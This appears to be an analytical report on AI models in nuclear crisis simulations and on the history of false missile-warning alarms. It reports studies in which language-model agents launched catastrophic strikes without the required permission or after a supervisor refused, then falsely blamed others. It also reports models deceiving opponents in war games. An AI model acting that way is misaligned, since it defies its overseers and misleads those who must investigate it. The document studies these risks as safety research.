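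The game's display encouraged the models to read accidents as deliberate. It showed each model what its opponent had announced and what the opponent then did, and flagged large gaps between the two as major escalations. It also listed the worst gaps as "significant past deceptions", so an accident that caused a wide enough gap would have appeared there as a deception. Human officers given such a briefing might well make the same mistake, so the result is weak evidence that language models are especially bad at recognising accidents. It is better evidence that a warning display shouldn't label an event as deliberate before anyone has established that it was.

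People can also easily lose the distinction between what a model chose and what happened by accident, as Payne's paper shows. Payne writes in the main text that GPT-5.2 chose 725 in one game and that an accident turned this into all-out war (1000), but in several footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose 1000.

### Did the rules favour escalation?

The aim of the game was to gain territory. The side that chose the higher rung usually gained it, in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A side won outright if its lead was large enough, and otherwise the side ahead at the end won. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a model could destroy its opponent's cities and still win.

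None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to concede. A simpler explanation is that conceding was usually a losing move. The briefings also encouraged nuclear use. According to one, success required "decisive nuclear action." According to another, the nuclear taboo had good reasons behind it, but all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation.

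Role-play probably mattered too. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic, and Gemini was playing him when it made its remarks about having a useful reputation for unpredictability. Claude made a similar remark in the same role.

Payne replies that all three models received the same kinds of briefing and played both sides, yet each kept its own pattern of behaviour. He also thinks a recognisable historical setting is useful because it lets the models draw on what they have learned about strategy. His reply explains why the models differed, but not why almost every game went nuclear. The best evidence that the rules did not determine the result is the game in which GPT-5.2 played itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling.

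### The experiment that started this work

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier, less warlike simulation. In each run, copies of the same model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started some runs with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no conflict. They told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention that it was a simulation.

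All five models escalated at times, often suddenly, and most did so even from the neutral start. The nations tended to enter arms races but rarely launched nuclear strikes. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that models became more willing to use nuclear weapons between 2024 and 2026. Payne's models were in a two-sided contest that one of them had to win, while Rivera's team gave its nations goals but no condition for winning. The newer models do seem more capable of sustained deception. In Payne's games, Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, then went well beyond its announced moves once the crisis turned nuclear.

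Rivera and colleagues warned that the details of their prompts probably affected the results, and that the results are not strong evidence of how such systems would behave in general. They added that a military would also give a model goals and historical context, so the experiment might still reveal something about real use.

### Agents that act without permission

In all of these games, the model had the authority to use nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models without that authority. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. The models acted as autonomous agents that were able to take a catastrophic action themselves, such as launching a nuclear strike.

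Some agents took the catastrophic action although nobody had told them to. Some did so without asking for the permission their instructions required, and others went ahead after a supervisor had refused. Agents also falsely blamed a third party afterwards. Xu and colleagues found that stronger reasoning did not reliably make the agents safer, and that it made them more likely to disobey a supervisor.

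This experiment comes closest of those here to an AI-initiated launch, because a human had withheld the order and the agent acted anyway. It shows that a ban written into a model's instructions is not a dependable safeguard. It provides much less evidence about how likely such a launch is. The agents could fire only because the researchers had given them a working launch command, which no state is known to have given a language model. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and newer ones might behave better or worse.

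### One model, very different results

Two experiments from August 2026 make it possible to compare how GPT-5.2 behaved in different settings. Neither repeats Payne's game exactly.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that also develops military decision software for the US government. In 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose whether to advise a real country to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The models faced no opponent, and the researchers asked every question five times.

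In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that they were advising a player in an academic game in which only their own side had nuclear weapons. Each model had to choose the last move, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it used nuclear weapons |
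|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a country once, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a country for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leads a country for 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 or above in every game |
| Touchent | Advises a side that can win safely by launching | 93% to 100% of runs |

These rates measure different things, since a long game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and a single question gives it one. Still, they vary too widely to establish GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons, and a government considering buying the model could find a study to support almost any view of it.

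The models in the benchmark recommended threatening nuclear use in about 8% to 22% of their answers, depending on the model, and recommended actual use much less often. They picked one of these two options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited those doctrines.

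Repeating a question could also change the answer. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. A single sensible answer in a demonstration is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

Touchent found that language could matter even more. When launching was unnecessary because its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When he kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. The instruction to reason in English therefore more than doubled the original English rate. With 30 runs for each condition, the exact percentages are uncertain, but these differences are too large to put down to chance. GPT-5.2 and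 several other models launched almost every time in every language, so a government couldn't rely on translating its prompts to make a model safe.

### Comparisons with people

A fair comparison would put human players in the same scenario as the models, because people also behave differently in games than in real wars. Neither Payne nor Jensen's team did this. Compared with real wars, in which nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, even a small rate of nuclear use in a game looks alarming.

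In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how language models and national-security experts played a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the models' responses could be more aggressive and changed with the scenario. They also note that the game had no nuclear options, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear use.

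Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research by John Emery, which found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use than others. One proposed explanation is that players feel the weight of a decision less when a computer presents it in abstract terms. Part of the models' aggression might therefore come from the format of the games.

Payne offers two explanations for why his models crossed the nuclear threshold so easily. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Or human restraint may be weaker than it looks, since we have only 80 years of nuclear crises to judge it by, none of which has ended in nuclear use, whether by luck or design. Payne can't tell from his experiment which explanation is right.

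### Playing, advising and acting

A model that launches nuclear weapons in a game might refuse in a situation it took to be real. When Touchent asked directly about using nuclear weapons, several models declined to answer, especially Claude Sonnet, which is partly why he presented the decision as a board game. Models also seem more cautious when predicting events than when playing a leader. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models about a real conflict involving Iran as it unfolded. They rated a nuclear detonation highly unlikely and nuclear threats much more plausible.

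This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can distinguish a real crisis from a simulated one only by its inputs. Someone who controlled those inputs could describe a real decision as an exercise.

Payne answers critics of the approach by saying that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but that he expects them to influence those decisions through work such as intelligence analysis and planning. If so, his results mainly concern the risk that leaders will follow bad advice. Rivera's team considered it safer to let a model advise than act, but warned that automation bias could still leave the model effectively making the decisions.

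When language models are used as advisers, the frequent nuclear threats in the benchmark may matter more than the rare recommendations to fire. Decision-makers would probably question a recommendation to launch a nuclear strike immediately. They could more easily accept a nuclear threat as one option among several, and a threat can start the escalation that makes later use more likely.

### A baseline for investigators

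Simulations could also help with attribution. If an AI agent tried to launch a weapon, investigators would want to know whether that was normal behaviour for the model in that situation or a sign that someone had interfered with it. They could answer more confidently if someone had already tested the model in thousands of similar simulations.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an untampered model attempts a launch in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and that a certain kind of tampering raises this to 500 in 1,000. Tampering therefore makes an attempted launch 500 times more likely. Investigators must also consider how likely tampering was before the attempt. If they had put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the model would still be about 20 times more likely to have acted on its own than to have been tampered with, even though it rarely attempts a launch on its own.

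The record would have to give rates from many runs, since the same model can give both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt. It would also have to come from the system in actual use, because Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version they tested. Payne's results are a reason to include deadlines in the tests, and Touchent's are a reason to test in every language the system might use. If the record showed that a model almost never launched without a deadline, and the logs contained one, investigators would know to ask where it had come from.

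A model's written reasons are less reliable evidence than its pattern of choices. Payne made his models write their assessments before they chose their moves, so that the reasoning could not simply be a later excuse. Yet in the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it. Touchent found that Claude launched in 1 of 13 runs when it used moral language in English, compared with 11 of 17 when it didn't, but he could not establish that the moral reasoning caused the restraint. Some agents in Xu's experiment blamed someone else, so investigators might find a false explanation in the logs even if nobody had planted one.

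## Establishing whether an attack is under way

Officers have to establish that there has been a launch before anyone can ask whether an AI, a fault or a saboteur caused it. The fullest public account of how they do this is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of two US senators who investigated a series of false alarms. It describes the US procedure, counts the alarms and traces what had gone wrong. The equipment has changed since then, but the United States still relies on agreement between two different kinds of sensor.

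### The warning procedure

In 1980, a warning went through up to six stages:

1. Infrared satellites detected the launch, and the system compared its heat signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles.
2. Radars then tracked the missile itself. Coastal radars would pick up a submarine's missile within minutes of its launch, and a second network would pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later.
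3. Duty officers at four command posts assessed the data. The posts were NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and a reserve centre in Maryland.
4. If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a "missile display conference". It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America.
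5. If he thought there might be, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Forces also began taking steps to survive an attack.
6. If the threat persisted, a "missile attack conference" brought in the president. Nobody had ever called one when the senators reported.

The satellites and radars work on different physical principles, so the same thing is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket flame to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a missile's radar echo. An infrared satellite wouldn't detect radar echoes from the moon, but a warning radar in Greenland did in 1960 and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

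However, the two kinds of sensor don't report at the same time. An intercontinental missile stays below the radars' horizon for the first minutes after launch, so the lack of a radar detection during that time is not evidence for or against the satellite's warning. Missiles from submarines leave even less time, and Hart and Goldwater noted that these missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts.

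The command posts also received some of the data by two routes. The satellites and the main coastal radars sent their readings directly to all four posts, and NORAD separately sent the other three its own analysis. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the readings behind it. The other radars, including those that would track intercontinental missiles, sent their data only to NORAD.

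### How often the alarms came

The system had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so it reported many events that turned out to be harmless.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences about a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

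The routine conferences dealt with natural phenomena, non-threatening launches and changes to the sensors. Duty officers held about four a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. They discussed a possible threat to North America about once every four days.

The four threat assessment conferences each had a different cause. In October 1979, a west coast radar misidentified a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. In November, test data appeared on the live screens. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four real missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, explained that the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In June, a faulty chip caused the fourth conference.

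Computer and communications failures also produced false data when no sensor had detected anything. NORAD staff thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of it before June 1980.

### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, involving 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the event to President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A test scenario had got into NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to the other posts.

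The attack on the screens looked realistic, but the direct sensor data showed that it was false. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, yet the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, although both were working normally. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the contradictions within a minute, and the conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident that there was no attack. The two figures may refer to different judgements.

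Some forces reacted before the officers had settled the question. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, at least ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him. Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation moved onto the live display in a way that NORAD could never reproduce exactly. Many accounts, including Forden's, say instead that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

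Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, writes in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, learned of the supposed attack by telephone at 3 a.m. and was a minute away from calling the president when he heard the alarm was false. Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so this well-known story can't be right as told. The alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, fits the time of the call better.

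Another night-time call is better documented. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, learned at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979 of an apparent missile launch off Oregon, which was actually the falling rocket body. Odom wrote that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

### The faulty chip, June 1980

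NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a chip in the device that prepared these messages failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo to Carter, gives the timing of the first alarm, on 3 June.

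| Time after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles, and the count soon jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| Soon afterwards | Another display shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have already landed |
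| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater report that officers were convinced the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. When SAC telephoned NORAD, the officers there saw no missiles on their own screen, because it received its data by another route. They also couldn't see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

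Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, says the right people recognised the alarm as false within two or three minutes, but it took half an hour to end, partly because nobody knew where the numbers were coming from. The officer in charge at the Pentagon eventually called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post had standing instructions to respond to such a conference, so it took off, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the president's command aircraft in Washington had taxied into position before an officer stopped it.

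Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. A software fix installed after the first alarm failed to catch them. SAC's crews started their engines again, and this time the alert lasted 17 minutes. False missiles had also appeared for six seconds on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 and the reserve centre's showed 9,000, but nobody acted on them.

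The repairs were mostly simple. NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. The command posts also kept a telephone line open so that people could contradict a false display immediately.

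Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to launching a nuclear war. Bomber crews had started their engines, but that is far short of ordering a strike, and no bomber took off. Brown's suggested answers to the public's questions were similarly reassuring, but in a more candid memo to Carter he called the situation "very serious" and said the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also wanted to ensure that repeated false alarms didn't lead people to ignore a real warning. The senators worried about whether officers could recognise a real attack that arrived while they were still looking for the source of false data.

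### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet alarm, which came from a new system, was harder to resolve because a sensor had detected something real. Soviet warning satellites viewed the edge of the Earth from a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space, which was meant to reduce false alarms from clouds and snow. But shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight towards the sensor. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that investigators later blamed software that couldn't handle such reflections.

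The system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite control centre, decided in less than five minutes that the report was false. He reasoned mainly that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew the system had flaws, and the Physics Today account adds that ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* describes his decision as largely a guess and quotes him as saying that he had "a funny feeling in my gut".

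Accounts differ on what Petrov's decision prevented. Forden says he refused to pass the alert to his superiors, but according to Peace Magazine, the system had already sent it automatically to the general staff. If so, they received the alarm anyway, and Petrov told them he believed it was false. Other people would still have had to decide on a launch, so his decision was not the only safeguard against a war.

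His argument about the number of missiles was reasonable. Podvig explains that the Soviet warning system's main purpose was to detect an attack large enough to threaten the country's ability to retaliate, and five missiles were far too few for that. But a larger attack could begin with a single missile. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it looked like a missile that might explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the device he would use to consult his military advisers about a launch. Forden thinks the satellites probably reassured him, since they monitored the American missile fields and would have shown no launches there.

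Neither satellites nor radars were reliable enough by themselves, since radar data contradicted a satellite in 1983 and satellite data probably contradicted a radar in 1995.

### What two alarms are worth

A calculation shows how much it matters whether the sensors are independent. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 274 years. Each of two sensors detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100. These figures are invented, but the false-alarm rate is close to the frequency of US threat assessment conferences, which were held on four of the 547 days in the senators' count.

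Ten million such days would include 100 attacks. The first sensor would detect 99 of them but also give about 100,000 false alarms. If it gave an alarm, the probability of an attack would therefore be only about 0.1%.

If the second sensor were independent of the first, both would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. The second would also give a false alarm on one in 100 of the days when the first did, or 1,000 days. So when both sensors gave an alarm, there would be an attack 98 times out of 1,098, or about 9% of the time.

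Now suppose both sensors use the same AI classifier to identify missiles, so that the second is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong. There would be 50,000 days with two false alarms instead of 1,000, and the probability of an attack after two alarms would be only about 0.2%.

The same result follows from multiplying odds. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. With the shared classifier, the second alarm multiplies them by only 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.

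In a severe crisis, the starting probability might be 1 in 100. The table compares the two situations.

| What the sensors show | Probability of attack on an ordinary day | Probability of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, nothing yet known from the other sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | 9% | 99% |
| Two alarms from sensors that share a classifier | 0.2% | 66% |
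| One alarm, contradicted by an independent sensor | 0.001% | 1% |

Two independent alarms on an ordinary day still leave an attack unlikely, but in a crisis they mean one is almost certainly under way. If the sensors share a classifier and the leader doesn't know it, the leader will think the chance of a mistake is 1 in 100 when it is really about 1 in 3, and nothing on the screens will show which figure is right.

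The last row describes what happened in 1979 and 1980. In this example, an independent sensor that detects nothing returns the probability of an attack to what it was before the alarm. This works only after the second sensor has had time to detect a missile, so the first few minutes are the hardest.

The starting probability is also a human judgement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that low tension between the superpowers in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the start. The National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult, but there was no confrontation under way that might have led to an attack. The Archive also cites Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, who argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the false alarms had coincided with serious tension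 or a Soviet missile test. The calculation supports his argument. Most of these alarms happened on ordinary days, so their safety record is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

### What AI could improve

AI could reduce false alarms and give people more time to check the remaining ones. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several possible uses. In 2024, Northrop Grumman, a US arms manufacturer, was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. The Pentagon also plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss.

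Better software would have helped in 1983, when the existing program couldn't handle reflected sunlight. It might also have shortened the June 1980 alarm by tracing the false numbers to their source. But the engineers who repaired the 1980 system used ordinary automation, such as a check that each message still matched the data that had gone into it. Ordinary automation can also detect when two screens disagree, so a government doesn't need a learned system for that.

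The gain in accuracy could be large if the sensors stay independent. Suppose AI reduced each sensor's false alarms from one day in 100 to one day in 1,000. Two independent alarms on an ordinary day would then mean a 91% chance of attack instead of 9%. But if the improvement came from a shared classifier, and the second sensor still repeated half of the first one's errors, two alarms would mean only about a 2% chance, which is lower than the 9% from the less accurate but independent sensors.

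Combining data is one of the main things people expect AI to do. Saltini and colleagues expect the US military to use it to combine readings from several sensors, to reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster. This can be useful, since a program may notice that a weak radar track matches a weak infrared signal. But officers would still need to see each sensor's own data as well as the combined result, because comparing data from separate sensors exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

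### Where AI could make warning worse

Two sensors with separate classifiers can still make the same errors if the training data for both left out the same unusual conditions. The alignment of sun, satellite and missile fields in 1983 was one such condition. Developers might not discover a gap like this until the conditions arose.

No mass nuclear attack has ever happened, so engineers would have to use simulations to train a classifier to recognise one. A classifier trained this way might be especially confident that a simulated attack, such as the test scenario of November 1979, was real. False alarms are frequent enough to count, but nobody can measure how many real attacks a system would miss, so a claim that it would detect 99% of them cannot be checked.

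Deliberate deception also makes the calculation unreliable, because the calculation assumes that errors happen at random and at a known rate, whereas an adversary would look for inputs that cause them. Researchers have shown that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a learned classifier misidentify it. An attacker might try to make a real missile look harmless, and someone who wanted to provoke a war might try to make something harmless look like a missile. The false-alarm rate engineers measured in peacetime would be little help in estimating how likely either attempt was to succeed.

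Even a perfectly accurate detector wouldn't settle whether an attack was under way. The four Soviet missiles of March 1980 were real, and a classifier that reported them would have been right, but officers still had to judge whether they were part of an attack. Agahi points out that this kind of judgement requires political and military context that AI systems may lack. An outage can also be ambiguous, because a sensor that stops reporting may have broken or been destroyed.

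### Automation bias

The officers in these alarms all overruled their computers, but they had good reasons to be suspicious, so these cases seem to be weak evidence against automation bias. In June 1980, the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Petrov was using a new system that he knew had problems. A more capable AI might give every post the same plausible picture, with a confidence score and an explanation, and it might have been right thousands of times before. An officer would then have much less reason to doubt it when it was wrong.

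Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment on how people use such advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People's reliance on the AI also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and what they were told about how thoroughly the system had been tested.

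The participants were members of the public, and identifying an aircraft in a survey is very different from judging a nuclear attack in a few minutes. Trained officers might do better, or the pressure might make them rely on the machine more. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that a short introductory course on AI would protect a warning crew, because the course might move people from distrust to overconfidence.

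Too little trust is also dangerous. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. A crew that had dismissed hundreds of false AI warnings might also dismiss a correct one. Exercises could test for both mistakes by giving crews some false warnings that look convincing and some true ones that look odd, then recording how often they check the direct sensor data before deciding.

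## Telling malfunction, human error and sabotage apart

Officers may establish that a missile is in flight, or that an alert is false, without knowing what caused the launch or the alert. Malfunction, human error and sabotage can look the same for the first few minutes, and occasionally for years. None of the best-documented cases involved an AI, but an investigator who suspected an AI would first have to rule out these three older explanations, which are hard to tell apart even when the equipment is simple.

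### The dead lines of November 1961

Early on 24 November 1961, lights on a board at SAC headquarters in Omaha indicated trouble with the radars that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The duty officers tried to call Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs and found the lines dead. According to *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a newspaper article published four months later, they reasoned that an enemy planning a massive attack might well destroy the radars first. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but there were no intelligence reports of Soviet preparations. An equipment fault seemed as unlikely as an attack, because SAC had duplicate circuits that in theory couldn't all fail together.

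Without waiting for an explanation, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered the bombers on alert, already loaded with hydrogen bombs, to the runways. No bomber took off. The lines came back after slightly more than four minutes, and the radars turned out to be unharmed.

The fault was at a point that all the duplicate lines passed through. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* shows how easy such a shared point was to miss. Data from the radar at Thule in Greenland had two routes to Colorado Springs. One used a submarine cable to Newfoundland. The other, fully working for only ten weeks, bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere by way of Baffin Island and Labrador. The routes were separate for most of their length, but both ended on commercial circuits into Colorado Springs. SAC's radar display also got its data from Colorado Springs. The warning lights and the dead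 telephones therefore probably had a single cause, although they looked like two separate signs of an attack.

Two routes that share a point can fail together far more often than independent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two routes is out of action for one hour in 1,000. If they are independent, both will be out in the same hour about once in 114 years, so an officer who loses both has good reason to suspect an enemy. But if both pass through a station that fails for one hour in 10,000, the officer will lose both about once every 14 months with no enemy involved.

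Accounts agree that the lines ran through a shared point, but not on what went wrong there. The best-known version, an essay by Alan Phillips reposted as NICAP's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started*, blames an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. Chiles (2014), in *DEFCON Diaries*, blames a telephone technician's error, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* blames an AT&T switch. SAC withheld the exact cause at the time. It is still unclear whether the cause was a malfunction or a human error, but separating the lines fixed the weakness in either case.

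Phillips adds that SAC radioed a B-52 flying near Thule, and that its crew contacted the radar station and reported no attack. This would have been a good check because the aircraft didn't depend on the broken lines. Chiles also mentions short-wave radio, but Fryklund's article describes the alarm as ending when the lines came back and doesn't mention the bomber. Phillips is wrong on at least one detail. The copy of his essay published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation lists the English radar at Fylingdales among those cut off, but that radar didn't begin operating until September 1963.

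Sabotage was a reasonable suspicion in 1961. That May, according to Chiles, radicals calling themselves the American Republican Army had dynamited three microwave towers in the western United States and interrupted SAC's alert network. Most analysts expected a Soviet first strike to begin with sabotage, so the Soviet Union was briefly and wrongly suspected. People could also do similar damage by accident, as when fishing trawlers cut the submarine cables that carried radar data.

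### The jamming that came from the sun, May 1967

On 23 May 1967, heavy radio interference hit the same warning radars, which by then stood in Alaska, Greenland and England. It looked like jamming, and commanders regarded full-scale jamming of warning radars as a potential act of war. SAC began preparing more bombers for take-off.

Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues (2016), in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, trace the interference to the sun. A group of sunspots was producing the most powerful radio burst recorded up to then, and the sun was in view of all three radar sites. Nobody measured the burst at the radars' own frequency of 440 megahertz, but a record reading at 606 megahertz leaves little doubt that it was extreme there too. Strictly speaking, the radars didn't malfunction. They were built to pick up faint radio energy, and they picked up a great deal of it from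 a source their operators weren't expecting.

Three radars thousands of kilometres apart are unlikely to break down in the same hour, so the pattern suggested enemy action rather than an equipment fault. But the failures had a shared cause in the sky, which inspecting the equipment would not have revealed.

The timing alone fitted several explanations. War was approaching in the Middle East, which made Soviet jamming plausible. NORAD had also accepted a major upgrade of the radar system as fully operational only eight days earlier, which made a fault in the upgrade an obvious possibility. The sun could be identified as the cause because a solar storm has effects that a jammer can't produce. An observatory in New Mexico detected the flares, and one in Massachusetts recorded the radio bursts. Short-wave links faded across the sunlit side of the Earth, including circuits of no military interest.

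A small team of Air Force solar forecasters worked alongside NORAD's decision-makers and used what observations they had to persuade them that the sun was the likely cause. Knipp told CBS News that the forecasters were still making their case while SAC was preparing more aircraft, and that the two streams of information seemed to be crossing at the Pentagon. The explanation had to be correct and also reach the right people. If the bombers had taken off, the radio disturbance would have made them hard to recall.

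Parts of this story depend on memory. Several of Knipp's co-authors were retired Air Force weather officers, and some had been involved in the events. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that there are no detailed accounts of what each bomber base did, although some crews apparently got as far as the runway. The solar measurements are much more reliable than the account of how close the bombers came to taking off.

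More than twenty years earlier, during the Second World War, radar operators had mistaken solar noise for enemy jamming. Specialists knew this, but such knowledge helps in a crisis only if one of them is on duty.

### Fifty missiles out of contact, October 2010

Early on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. These were one-ninth of the country's land-based nuclear missiles, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*. The Air Force said it could still have launched them through an airborne control centre.

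The number of missiles that dropped out helped narrow down the cause, though it couldn't distinguish a failure from interference. John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, told a panel reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 300 shifts of 24 hours he had seen a single missile drop out three or four times. At that rate, fifty separate faults at once are too unlikely to consider, so something common to all the missiles must have failed or someone must have interfered with it.

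An Air Force spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, described the suspected mechanism to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Control centres continually query each missile about its condition. The queries fell out of step and blocked one another, like 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie channel. The crews needed the 45 minutes to find and isolate the problem.

The failure also seems to have disabled one way of detecting sabotage. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), drawing on press reports, lists intrusion alarms among the systems that went offline. (It attributes the outage to a power failure, which the Air Force denied.) Guards with television cameras went to all 50 sites, which took several hours, according to DVIDS's *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*. They found no sign of malicious action. That is good evidence that nobody had broken into a silo,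 but the cameras couldn't have detected an intrusion through the network.

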